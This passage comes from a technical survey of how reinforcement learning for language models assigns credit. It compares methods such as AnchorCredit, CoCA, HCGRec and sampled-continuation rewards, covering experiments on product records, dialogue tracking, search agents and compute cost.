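where ωₖ is the weight of field k and Aᵏ is the rollout's advantage on that field. If the choice of token t has no effect on field k, that field's term averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline does. Leaving it out removes noise and nothing else. With three independent fields of equal weight and variance, keeping only the relevant one cuts the variance of the multiplier to a third.

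If the token does affect field k, though, leaving out the term discards real signal and changes what training optimizes. Only in a few cases is it clear whether a token affects a field. For example, foldability comes last in the record, so its token can't affect the weight or dimensions before it. But a sentence of reasoning comes before every field and could affect all of them.

### How AnchorCredit divides the credit

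AnchorCredit estimates which fields a sentence relates to from the model's attention. When a language model processes a token, its attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information each head takes from them. The method works as follows:

1. It normalizes each field's reward within the group to get one advantage per field. It then rescales these advantages across the batch, because a yes-or-no field such as foldability leaves more groups with nothing to compare.
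2. It measures the attention from each field's value back to each sentence of reasoning, averaged over layers, heads and tokens. For each sentence, it converts the results into shares that add up to 100% across the fields.
3. It sorts the shares and finds the largest gap between neighbours. With three fields, the gap must be at least 16.7 percentage points. The fields above the gap pass this gate if their shares also exceed one third.
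4. If one field passes, the sentence gets that field's advantage. If several pass, it gets their average, unless some are positive and others negative. In that case the field with the largest share decides.
5. If no field passes, the sentence falls back on the rollout's overall advantage.

Each value's tokens get their field's advantage directly. A last step rescales the advantages of all tokens and limits them to between −3 and 3.

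For the earbuds, the model got foldability right and came close on weight (50 grams instead of 40). Its dimensions were 65 × 65 × 35 mm instead of 125 × 116 × 24 mm. GRPO gave every token an advantage of +1.62, including the reasoning about dimensions. AnchorCredit separated the sentences:

| What the sentence does | Weight share | Dimensions share | Foldability share | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
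| Identifies the product | 29.9% | 39.2% | 30.9% | +1.65 (fallback) |
| Estimates the size of the box | 13.2% | 84.0% | 2.8% | −0.30 |
| Estimates the weight | 85.3% | 10.4% | 4.3% | +1.68 |
| Concludes that the item can't fold | 3.9% | 10.7% | 85.4% | +0.72 |

### Results on records and dialogues

Li and colleagues tested this on ProductAttr, their set of 7,200 products with photos and text, and on Nutrition5k, where a model estimates the fat, carbohydrates and protein in a dish from a photo. For numerical fields, the error is the total absolute error divided by the total of the true values. Foldability uses F1, which combines precision and recall. The model was Qwen3.5-4B:

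| Training | Weight error | Dimensions error | Foldability F1 | Average nutrition error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.86% | 22.48% | 89.55% | 35.02% |
| GDPO | 26.23% | 20.54% | 88.29% | 38.72% |
| GRPO with AnchorCredit | 25.12% | 19.68% | 91.31% | 33.05% |

GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalizes each field's reward before adding them up, but still applies the result to the whole response. On products, it achieves 81% of AnchorCredit's improvement on weight and 69% on dimensions without directing credit to particular sentences. It does worse than GRPO on foldability and nutrition, so rescaling rewards isn't a full substitute for directing credit.

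The table also shows only one training run per method. Over three training seeds, the average weight error was 28.35% for GRPO and 26.10% with AnchorCredit, a gap of 2.25 points compared with 5.74 in the table. The gap in dimensions shrank from 2.80 points to 1.05, while the gap in foldability stayed at about 1.7. The three seeds include the run in the table, so the weight error in the other two must have averaged about 27.1% for GRPO and 26.6% with AnchorCredit. Most of the table's gain in weight therefore comes from one poor GRPO run.

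The nutrition result depends on the prompt. With a prompt that didn't limit how often the model could check and revise its work, AnchorCredit reduced the error for carbohydrates and protein but increased it for fat. The average error was 32.7% with or without AnchorCredit.

The strongest result is on dialogue state tracking, in which the model records what a user has asked for, such as a city, a date and a number of guests. On the Schema-Guided Dialogue benchmark, joint goal accuracy, which counts a record as correct only if every slot (field) is right, rose from 75.31% to 81.31%. Credit for separate fields therefore produced more fully correct records, as well as raising average accuracy per slot from 94.48% to 96.48%.

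Records in this benchmark average about eight slots. The gain was about 6 points for records with more than three slots and about 2 points for the rest. That fits the variance argument, since more fields mean more irrelevant rewards to remove, but the longer records may also leave more room for improvement. Each method again had a single training run. On another benchmark, extracting the participants in events from news articles, joint accuracy rose from 16.30% to 17.95%, an increase within the uncertainty from the choice of test documents.

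### The reasoning matters more than the values

Li and colleagues also applied the separate advantages to only part of the response:

| Text that gets credit by field | Weight error | Dimensions error | Foldability F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30.86% | 22.48% | 89.55% |
| Field values only | 30.80% | 21.88% | 89.39% |
| Reasoning only | 25.27% | 19.90% | 92.54% |
| Both | 25.12% | 19.68% | 91.31% |

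Applying separate credit only to the reasoning produces almost all of the reduction in weight error, while applying it only to the values hardly changes the error. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning has usually determined the value by the time the model writes it. Once the model has written that the earbuds weigh roughly 50 grams, the number in the record is nearly certain, and nearly certain tokens have small gradients.

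If this result holds up, a method that divides credit only within the final record will miss most of the benefit whenever the model reasons first. But these results also come from single training runs. GRPO's weight error was almost four points lower on the other two seeds, so the 5.5-point difference between the second and third rows needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

Dividing credit among sentences of the reasoning also worked better than dividing it among individual tokens. The weight error was 25.12% with sentences and 27.01% with tokens, and the dimensions error was 19.68% with sentences and 20.40% with tokens. Foldability was nearly the same. Averaging over a sentence probably smooths out attention to individual words that has little to do with their meaning.

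### Other ways to connect text with a score

A developer can avoid estimating the connection between a field and its reasoning by fixing the output format. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to solve a mathematics problem in one block and state its confidence in the next. The solution block's advantage depends on whether the solution is correct, and the confidence block's on how well the stated confidence matches the outcome.

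The second block, which states confidence, needs a different baseline because it follows a different solution in each rollout. Suppose two correct solutions are followed by confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones by 0.3 and 0.5. The reward is minus the squared error, which gives −0.01, −0.09, −0.09 and −0.25, with a mean of −0.11. Measured against that mean, the 0.7 scores +0.02. Measured against the mean for the two correct solutions, −0.05, it scores −0.04, which makes more sense because 0.9 was the better confidence to state. The method therefore compares each confidence block only with blocks that follow a solution of the same correctness.

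With a 3-billion-parameter model, this baseline gave 67.9% accuracy, versus 66.4% with the ordinary group mean. A hand-designed reward that combines correctness and confidence reached 68.7%, but the model trained with it stated its confidence in a less well-calibrated way. The separate blocks were therefore competitive but not clearly better. Pavlenko and colleagues acknowledge that they also require known boundaries. A product record would need one block of reasoning per field, and it isn't obvious where to put the sentence that identifies the product.

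*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) instead trains a second model to predict how relevant each token is to each requirement in a user's instructions. A large model creates the training data by marking the relevant text in responses, including some that were minimally edited to break a requirement. During reinforcement learning, a token's score for a requirement is its predicted relevance, made positive if the response meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The method normalizes these scores within the response, averages them over the requirements, and adds half the result to the usual group advantage.

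On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, a 4-billion-parameter model met every requirement for 85.2% of prompts, compared with 83.0% when all tokens got equal weight. Random weights lowered the score to 70.4%, so misplaced credit can be much worse than equal credit for every token.

Some requirements have no particular location. Writing everything in capital letters concerns every token, so normalizing within the response leaves almost no difference between tokens. A missing word also has no token to which a score can be assigned. When a response had to begin with "My Answer:" but began with "Answer:", the relevance scores were low everywhere. Li and colleagues adapted this method to product records and got a weight error of 29.87%, only a point below GRPO. Their relevance model learned from only 608 responses, so the method may be capable of better results.

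The model in training can also estimate relevance itself. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for open-ended medical and scientific questions, where a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria. It first splits the rollout's advantage into one signed amount per criterion. If two criteria are each worth half the points and half the group meets each one, a response that meets only the first gets +0.25 for the first and −0.25 for the second. These sum to zero, so broadcasting the total to every token would teach the model nothing from this response.

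Then they run the response through the model again with one criterion added to the prompt. Tokens where this changes the next-token probabilities most get more of that criterion's credit, but the judge's verdict alone determines whether the credit is positive or negative. This agrees with the earlier experiment by He and colleagues, in which such shifts poorly predicted the sign of a token's credit.

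In more than half of the rollouts, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the overall advantage. The average score over seven benchmarks was 60.3% with broadcasting and 64.5% with *CoCA*'s method. Using the same token weights for every criterion gave 61.7%, so most of the gain required separate weights. Shuffling the weights among token positions gave 53.1%, which is lower than the 55.3% scored before reinforcement learning.

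### Reasoning that can be checked directly

All of these methods start with a score for the output and look for the text responsible for it. For item codes, *From Interests to Semantic IDs*, by Zhu and colleagues, instead makes the reasoning checkable. Before the code, the model writes three or four search queries, each a guess at what the customer wants next. A fixed search engine runs each query against the catalogue, and a query succeeds if the customer's actual next item is among the top 50 results.

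A rollout earns the retrieval reward if any of its queries succeeds. When its retrieval advantage is positive, only the successful queries share it. If none of its queries succeed but another rollout in the group has a successful query, all its queries share the negative advantage. The final code's credit depends only on whether the code is correct.

The ablation holds the retrieval reward fixed and changes where its advantage goes. The table shows Recall@10, averaged over three training seeds:

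| Text that gets the retrieval advantage | Office | Games | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval reward | 0.1512 | 0.0856 | 0.1387 |
| Whole response | 0.1644 | 0.0953 | 0.1442 |
| All queries | 0.1662 | 0.1073 | 0.1541 |
| Successful queries, or all if none succeeds | 0.1765 | 0.1195 | 0.1602 |

Better placement accounts for 48% of the total gain on office products, 71% on games and 74% on industrial goods. These results are better evidence for directing credit than AnchorCredit's, because the reward stays the same and the averages cover several training runs.

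A successful query is a good guess about the customer, but the model may not have used that guess when writing the code. On games, the right item was in the model's top ten for 27.6% of customers for whom a query had found it, and for 4.8% of the others. Some customers are easier to predict, which would help both the queries and the code and could contribute to this gap. Zhu and colleagues caution that nobody has verified that the reasoning faithfully explains the model's behaviour.

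### One sentence, several fields

Assigning each stretch of reasoning to one field works only if that text mainly affects that field. Li and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, label 7,807 sentences of product reasoning by field. It assigned 5,124 to one field, 2,557 (about a third) to several, and 126 to none. "Rigid plastic", for example, is evidence about both weight and foldability.

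AnchorCredit partly allows for this. Two of the three fields can pass the gate, and a sentence with nearly equal shares falls back on the overall advantage, which is reasonable for text that affects everything. But when two selected fields have opposite signs, the method drops one of them. If a sentence led to a correct weight and wrong dimensions, the update should include both, even if they partly cancel.

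Li and colleagues tried a version that removed the gate and averaged all the fields' advantages, weighted by attention share. This version had a weight error of 26.91% and a dimensions error of 19.95%, compared with 25.76% and 19.56% for a matching run of the full method. The uncertainty from the choice of test products is larger than either difference, so the one-field rule has little clear support. *Rubrics to Tokens* and *CoCA* don't need the rule, because both let a token receive credit from several requirements at once.

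SAPO relies on the assumption more heavily because it pairs each block of reasoning with one code token, even though every code token can depend on all three blocks. If the first block describes the right kind of product but the wrong brand, it may help with the first token and cause an error in the third. SAPO would still give the block credit only for the first token.

If each code token were written directly after its block, the third block could no longer affect the first two tokens, so ignoring their rewards when crediting that block would introduce no error. This would solve only half of the problem, because the first block would still affect all three tokens. Zheng and colleagues put all the reasoning before the code because this makes it efficient to restrict the code to real items. To test the pairing directly, one could match the blocks with the wrong tokens and see whether accuracy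 falls, much as *CoCA* shuffles its weights.

### Does attention show influence?

On responses written by GPT-5, AnchorCredit's choice of fields matched Terra's labels with an F1 of 73.6%, compared with 64.4% for a keyword search. When naming only the main field, AnchorCredit was right for 92.3% of the sentences it assigned, and the keyword search for 90.2%. Attention is therefore at least as good as keywords for identifying what a sentence is about.

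But the labels come from a model that read the text, so they don't show whether a sentence changed the answer. A sentence can discuss the weight at length without affecting the number. The shares can also mislead, because they compare fields with each other and leave out how much any field depends on the sentence. In the earbuds example, the line that only opens the record had a foldability share of 71.6% and got the same credit as the reasoning about foldability.

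Researchers have long doubted that attention explains a model's predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two studies from 2019. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the most attention often changed little. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to measure how much each sentence affected later ones. On average, this effect had a correlation of only 0.22 with the attention the sentence received from selected heads.

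*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studied models that reason about images and found that changing only which parts of the image a model attended to while answering changed its answers. But even ideal attention recovered just 49% to 60% of the cases that a richer form of reasoning had solved.

A stricter check would intervene in the reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes the earlier pieces of text that a method ranks highest and measures how much less probable the later text becomes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) intervenes on the model's parameters and measures how much the model's confidence in the answer changes. The first test could be applied to a record by removing the sentences that AnchorCredit assigns to the weight field and checking whether the weight becomes less probable while the other fields stay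 the same.

Training can also use such a comparison directly. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write code to crop or zoom into an image. The method has the agent answer just before it uses the tool and again after it has considered the result. The tool call gets positive credit if the answer went from wrong to right, and a penalty if it went from right to wrong. That penalty applies to the code and the reasoning after it, but not to the reasoning before the call, which had already led to the right answer.

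With a checker for each field, the same comparison could show that a passage corrected the weight but did not change the dimensions. It would still miss some useful sentences. For example, a sentence noting that the earbuds come in a padded box might change nothing until the next sentence adds up the weights, and the second sentence would then get all the credit.

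## Is the real problem a lack of successful answers?

If all eight rollouts in a group fail an exact-match check, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero. Finding the sentence that caused the mistake doesn't help, because there is no credit to assign to it. Some researchers therefore think the shortage of successful answers matters more than the choice of action unit.

### Dividing a zero

Many of the methods described so far, including GRPO-λ and those that weight tokens by their influence or sensitivity, give token t a share wₜ · A of the rollout's advantage A. If all the rollouts in a group get the same result, A is 0 and every share is 0 whatever the weights are, so these methods need a group with mixed results.

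Other methods add information that the final verdict doesn't contain. VinePPO and SPO sample new continuations from partial answers, which helps if at least one continuation succeeds. SAPO, AnchorCredit and PROOF-R1 check parts of the answer or steps of the reasoning, which helps if at least one check gives different results across rollouts. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) similarly concludes that the various methods for hard reasoning problems all add some signal.

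Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens without any successes. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a star-shaped graph, with ten paths of ten nodes leading out from a centre, and asked for the path to a particular end node. The model never found one. They then trained it separately with Dr. GRPO, VinePPO, a method that rewards steps for improving a second model's chance of finishing, and a method that encourages varied attempts. The success rate stayed at zero with all four, even though they ran the two step-level methods for about five times as long as the others.

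On a smaller graph, with three paths of three nodes, the model started with a success rate of about 20%. All four methods learned to solve the task, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO. Finer credit assignment sped up learning when the model already had some successes, but it couldn't make up for a lack of them.

Getting a training signal from a stronger second model didn't work either. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These models produced non-zero step advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, but the model being trained still failed and often ended up repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the second models behaved too differently from the one being trained.

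Mixing in easier graphs, with five paths of five nodes, did work with the exact-match reward unchanged. Graphs with only two paths didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and stop. None of these methods checked the nodes of the path separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether part-level checks would have worked.

### Hints for item codes that are out of reach

With item codes, the first token can put the target out of reach. If the model never writes 12, it can't recommend item 12-200-7, and exact match gives all its attempts a 0. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, propose a method called HCGRec, which reveals the beginning of the correct code during training. It chooses the hints once, before reinforcement learning starts:

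1. The supervised starting model generates 16 codes for each training prompt. If one of them is the target, the prompt gets no hint.
2. Otherwise, HCGRec adds the first token of the target to the prompt, and the model generates 16 completions.
3. If they all miss, HCGRec reveals a second token and then a third, stopping as soon as a completion matches the target. The codes have four tokens, so the model always writes at least one itself.

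The hinted tokens need different treatment from the generated ones. If the hint is 12, the model didn't choose that token, so GRPO has no action there to reward or penalize. GRPO therefore updates only the tokens after the hint. But real customers don't come with hints, so the model must still learn to write 12 itself. HCGRec adds a supervised loss for this:

L = L_GRPO(tokens after the hint) − λ Σₜ log π(y*ₜ | x, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁)

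The sum runs over the hinted tokens, y* is the target code, and x is the prompt without the hint. The main experiments use λ = 0.005.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Amazon purchases of musical instruments, art supplies and games, using groups of 16. Near the end of training without hints, about 55% of groups for art supplies and 63% for instruments were uniform. With hints, these shares fell to about 12% and 17%. The drop is partly due to HCGRec selecting hints that have already led to a success. It shows that the training prompts became easier, but not that the model can solve them without hints.

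The table shows how often the customer's next item was among the model's top 10 or top 50 recommendations, without hints:

| Category and measure | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | HCGRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, top 10 | 0.1094 | 0.1179 | 0.1180 |
| Arts, top 10 | 0.1164 | 0.1215 | 0.1257 |
| Games, top 10 | 0.0804 | 0.0825 | 0.0857 |
| Instruments, top 50 | 0.1844 | 0.1681 | 0.1985 |
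| Arts, top 50 | 0.1941 | 0.1906 | 0.2006 |
| Games, top 50 | 0.1998 | 0.1815 | 0.2012 |

GRPO made the top-50 results worse than before reinforcement learning in every category, while HCGRec made them better. TIGER, which uses no reinforcement learning, still had the best top-50 results for arts and games. HCGRec's top-10 gains over GRPO are much smaller. On instruments, the top-10 difference is about two of 17,112 customers, and GRPO did slightly better in the top five.

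HCGRec made most of the uniform groups usable, but top-10 accuracy hardly changed in one category and rose by only about 4% in the other two. One likely reason is that a hinted group has no alternatives to compare for the hinted token, which may have been the hard part. The supervised loss is meant to fill this gap, but it made little difference to top-10 accuracy. Hints without it scored 0.1189, 0.1248 and 0.0857 in the three categories. Raising λ to 0.1 made recommendations worse.

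### The same credit, spread out or concentrated

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward and the action unit separately. It used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles shop customers' requests over many turns, for example by looking up an order and exchanging a product. A checker compares the final database with the correct one.

For each of five seeds, they collected one batch of rollouts from a 14-billion-parameter model. They then trained separate copies of the model on that same batch for a single policy update, changing only the reward or how they divided it. The score in the table is the share of required database changes that the agent made correctly on new tasks:

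| Reward | Turns that get credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 0.522 |
| Right or wrong | All | 0.484 |
| Share of fields correct | All | 0.563 |
| Share of fields correct, rounded to three levels | All | 0.560 |
| Share of fields correct | Turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Share of fields correct | Random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 |

With credit for all turns, the graded reward beat the binary one by 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.149). Rounding the graded reward to 0, 0.5 or 1 kept 96% of that gain, so little of the gain depended on precise scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to groups in which every rollout fails. On average, 65% of groups contained rollouts with different rewards under the binary reward, compared with 90% under the graded one.

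That can't be the whole explanation, because training with the binary reward left the model worse than no training, and a group that produces no update can't directly make the model worse. It could do so indirectly, because gradient clipping gave every version an update of the same size. The binary version therefore took an equally large step in a direction based on fewer groups.

The last two rows use the same graded reward but concentrate each rollout's advantage on a few turns. In 98% of rollouts, all the measurable progress came from one turn, the one that changed the database. But success usually took five to eight tool calls, and the earlier ones were lookups that got no credit, even though an agent can't exchange an order it hasn't found. Crediting random turns did no worse than crediting the turns that made progress, although the confidence interval for the difference is wide (−0.07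 to +0.10).

These two versions also gave each rollout less total credit, since broadcasting gives every turn the full advantage. A second experiment, run with 20 seeds on the function-calling benchmark BFCL, kept the total fixed. Compared with splitting the credit equally among all turns, the success rate was 4.8 points lower when one turn got all the credit and 1.7 points lower when about three turns shared it. When all the tool calls shared it, the rate was 1.0 point higher, which is within the margin of error.

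Fine units risk leaving necessary text in structured outputs without credit. SAPO avoids this because each block of reasoning shares the verdict on its code token. Crediting only the values in a product record would leave necessary text uncredited, and the values-only version of AnchorCredit did gain almost nothing over GRPO. Another way to cover the whole response is to pass later rewards back to earlier steps, as CAPER does with clauses. In a smaller test with five seeds, this did about as well as crediting every turn.

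Zhou and colleagues also simulated a chain of steps in which each step counts only if all the earlier ones are right. Crediting steps individually worked better than crediting them all equally only when the checker could judge about 80% of the necessary steps. An item code written without reasoning easily meets that condition because the checker can judge every token, but a page of reasoning followed by a code probably doesn't.

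These are multi-turn agent tasks, though, and the experiments cover only the first update. Over a longer run, each version would collect its own rollouts and the ranking might change. The measurements are also noisy. When Zhou and colleagues retested the same trained models, one seed's score moved by 0.16, twice the main effect, so they compared versions only within the same round of testing.

### Progress inside a failed search

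A search agent can find the right document and still give the wrong answer. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to get a training signal from groups in which every answer is wrong. The agent can search up to three times before it answers. After each search, a frozen copy of the model receives only the question and the documents found so far. The potential Φ is the average log-probability per token that this copy gives to the reference answer. The copy doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't raise Φ by hinting at an answer there.

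In the main version, the return of search k is

Uₖ = (Φ after the last search − Φ before search k) / 6

Suppose Φ is −8 before any search and then −4, −7 and −7 after the three searches. The first search gets (−7 + 8)/6 ≈ +0.17, the second gets (−7 + 4)/6 = −0.5, and the third gets 0. The first search found something useful, and the second added documents that made the right answer less likely.

The method compares each return with those of the four rollouts in the other half of the group. Under GRPO's usual normalization, if one rollout in eight had a positive return and the rest had 0, its advantage would be about +2.47 however small that return is. Comparing the return with four zeros and dividing by a fixed minimum of 0.25 gives 0.17/0.25 ≈ +0.67 instead. The method limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the usual advantage. The amount added can't be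 positive for a search that returns only documents the agent has already found.

About 40% of the 3-billion-parameter model's training groups contained no correct answer, and the method produced a signal in 97.8% of those groups. Compared with GRPO, it raised average exact-match accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks from 37.19% to 38.22% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 37.82% to 42.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger gain may be partly due to a weak baseline, since GRPO's larger model was barely better than its smaller one and RLOO reached 40.56%.

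Wang and colleagues also changed which text got the extra credit. They did this with the 3-billion-parameter model and a variant that limits how much any one search can add:

| Text that gets the search credit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.19% |
| Search query only | 35.27% |
| Whole response | 36.42% |
| Search query and the reasoning before it | 38.05% |

The query-only version had a signal in 98.0% of all-fail groups, almost the same share as the full method, but it did worse than GRPO. This result is a strong objection to the idea that contrast is all that matters. The extra information helped only when the credit also reached the reasoning that led to the query, much as in AnchorCredit's experiments on product records. However, the whole-response version also differed in other details, because it used only the first search's credit and did not check for repeated documents.

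### When contrast or successes are not enough

It's easy to create differences between failed answers, but harder to make those differences meaningful. *My FAULT* (2026) trains agents with their own diagnoses of what went wrong. In one group, all eight attempts to find some lettuce and put it on a side table failed, so the outcome advantage was zero, but the total penalties from the diagnoses ranged from 0.93 to 6.13, which gave the algorithm something to compare. However, only 82 of 300 failed attempts had their largest penalty on the step that a separate judge considered decisive.

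*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) ranks wrong answers by how uncertain the model was near the beginning of each answer and gives them different advantages. It reports that models trained this way solve more hard prompts when given several attempts. Models often make no progress on a hard prompt for many training steps and then suddenly start solving it, so some early exploration may be useful even when it fails. But uncertainty doesn't show whether an answer was close to correct.

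Even real successes may not be enough for a model to learn from. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found that a substantial share of hard examples stayed unsolved although the model sometimes answered them correctly during training. Existing optimization and sampling techniques didn't fix this. Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to flaws in how the model represents these examples, which more varied training data didn't repair. For such prompts, more contrast or a finer action unit may not help.

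However, some prompts look impossible only because the model solves them too rarely for a few attempts to include a success. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines how reliable such difficulty labels are.

### Part-level checks also create contrast

Supporters of finer units can reply that checking parts separately provides contrast, since answers that all fail as a whole can still differ on a part. The graded reward in *Coverage, Not Targeting* also comes from checking separate database fields, so the paper's result supports part-level checks, even though it counts against concentrating credit on a few turns.

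Separate advantages can also produce contrast from scores the algorithm already has. Suppose two of four product records have the right weight and wrong dimensions, and the other two have the reverse. If both fields count equally, all four totals are the same, and GRPO makes no update. Comparing each field separately gives the correct values an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. An algorithm that adds up the scores before comparing rollouts can't recover this difference by redistributing the advantage afterwards.

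Hints and part-level checks overlap, but each works in cases where the other doesn't. If the model writes the correct first token, 12, only 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts won't contain it. Every rollout in those groups fails a check on that token, so the check gives no difference in reward to learn from, while HCGRec's supervised loss can still make 12 more likely. But if even one rollout writes 12 without a hint, a token-level check rewards it directly.

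### What an experiment would hold fixed

An experiment on item codes could separate the two explanations by training four versions of a model. These would cover each combination of hints or no hints with one advantage per rollout or one per code token. All four would need the same starting model, training prompts, token scores, number of generated tokens and total credit. The versions with one advantage per rollout would add up each rollout's token scores before comparing rollouts, so that they had the same information as the others.

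Even with the same scores, separate advantages would produce updates in some groups where the totals are equal. The first comparison should therefore use identical rollouts and only the groups in which both versions produce an update, so that any difference comes from how the algorithm divides credit. Adding the remaining groups would show how much the extra updates help. A control that assigns each advantage to the wrong token, like the random turns in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, would show whether the location of the credit matters.

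The final test should count exact matches on prompts without hints, after many updates and over several training seeds. SAPO's ablation is the closest existing test, but it didn't hold the share of usable groups fixed.

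## Does finer credit repay its cost in compute?

A fair comparison of action units has to account for how much text each method generates. VinePPO samples nine continuations from every step of a solution, uses them to estimate values and then discards them. GRPO could use the same compute for more rollouts and more updates. A plot of accuracy against the number of updates does not show this difference.

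### The price of one update

Suppose a method cuts each rollout into six equal segments and samples k continuations from each of the five cuts. One continuation from each cut covers 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of a rollout, which adds up to 2.5 rollouts. The method therefore generates the equivalent of about 2.5 × k extra rollouts for every rollout it trains on. With k = 4, that is ten extra rollouts, or 10/11 ≈ 91% of all generated tokens.

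Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a reward of this type and measured the same share, 91%. Their experiments comprise 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, all on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They preregistered each study, meaning that they wrote down its hypotheses and main comparisons before running it. They compared methods after equal numbers of updates, equal numbers of generated tokens and equal training time. (*Goldilocks RL* (2026), a study of how to choose training prompts, reports results on the same three scales.)

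Their sampled-continuation reward gives each segment the change in estimated value from its start to its end, and adds this to GRPO's usual advantage. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and k = 4, the ranking depended on what they held equal:

| Held equal | Accuracy compared with GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

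Within the token budget, GRPO made 584 updates and the sampled-continuation reward made 50. The performance gap between them is 14.3 points at equal tokens but only 7.8 at equal training time, because continuations take less time per token. The model generates them in large batches and, unlike rollouts, doesn't train on them. With the same number of tokens, GRPO trained for 0.43 hours and the other method for 0.14. The 7.8-point gap is therefore more relevant to a developer who rents processors by the hour.

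Some of the gap also comes from a tight length limit. Responses could have at most 380 tokens, and before training, 73% hit that limit. The model therefore also had to learn to finish within the limit, and more updates helped with that. At the end of the budget, the limit still cut off 67% of responses with the sampled-continuation reward but only 22% with GRPO. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points.

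### Cheaper ways to estimate values

The obvious way to save compute is to sample fewer continuations. Singh and colleagues tried this with twelve new training seeds:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Updates within the token budget | Accuracy at the budget | Gap to GRPO at equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 0% | 599 | 41.2% | |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | 34.3% | −2.2 points |
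| 2 | 83% | 92 | 29.9% | −5.1 points |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | 26.3% | −7.8 points |

A single continuation did best of the three, even though it can only estimate a value as 0 or 1. At k = 4, the randomness of the continuations accounted for only about 4% of the update's average squared size, so extra continuations had little noise to remove.

This noise did more harm in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (Teng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which estimated a separate value at each token from eight continuations. The advantages of early tokens often had the wrong sign, and training did worse than GRPO. Early in a response, the success rate after almost any prefix is still close to the model's average on the prompt, so the differences to estimate are tiny. The results may differ because Teng, Bai and colleagues based the advantage at each position entirely on such estimates,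 whereas Singh and colleagues kept GRPO's advantage as a base.

*ForkGRPO* (2026), which trains a different type of language model, measured how often estimates from a few continuations agree with estimates from 32 on whether value rose or fell. They agreed 74.4% of the time with two continuations and 92.3% with eight. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 32 continuations, so agreement with a fresh set would probably be lower.

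In another preregistered study, with the 768-token limit and eight seeds, Singh and colleagues gave four variants as much training time as GRPO needed to use up its token budget:

| Variant | Gap to GRPO (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 points (−4.3 to −2.4) |
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 points (−2.8 to +0.5) |
| VinePPO-style advantages, four steps per batch | −1.1 points (−1.7 to −0.4) |
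| Two continuations per cut, also used for training | −5.2 points (−6.3 to −4.1) |

Training on the continuations, as SPO does with its tree, uses text that would otherwise be discarded. But here it raised the time per update from 6 seconds with GRPO to 45 seconds. The result for one continuation per cut is inconclusive because the interval includes both a small gain and a clear loss.

Using a critic requires no continuations. This study's critic was a simple linear model that predicts success from the language model's internal state. One version credited each segment with the change in predicted value and ended 0.4 points below GRPO with the same number of tokens, which is within the margin of error. Another subtracted the predicted value from the final reward and ended 0.7 points above GRPO. But fitting the critic increased training time by nearly a quarter, and at equal training time the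 two versions ended 1.2 and 0.7 points below GRPO.

### Can a quick test replace a training run?

Researchers often check a new reward by asking whether its update points in a direction that raises accuracy. Singh and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call gradient efficiency:

efficiency = (E[u · h])² / E[‖u‖²]

Here u is the method's update and h is a separate estimate of the direction in which accuracy rises fastest. The numerator is large when u and h point in similar directions, and the denominator is large when updates are big or noisy.

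Per update, the reward with four continuations per cut was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO. Per generated token, it was 0.15 times as efficient, compared with 0.27 for two continuations and 0.45 for one. The three ranked in the same order in training, but the test predicted the size of the effect less well. If a method with efficiency e learned as much from each token as GRPO learns from e tokens, one continuation per cut would have reached 35.9% accuracy, but it reached 34.3%. Across five rewards, including the two critics, this prediction was too high by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average.

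An error of that size matters when the expected gain is a point or two, and it could also affect the ranking of close competitors. The critic that credits changes in value ranked higher in the test than the one that provides a baseline, but the baseline critic finished ahead.

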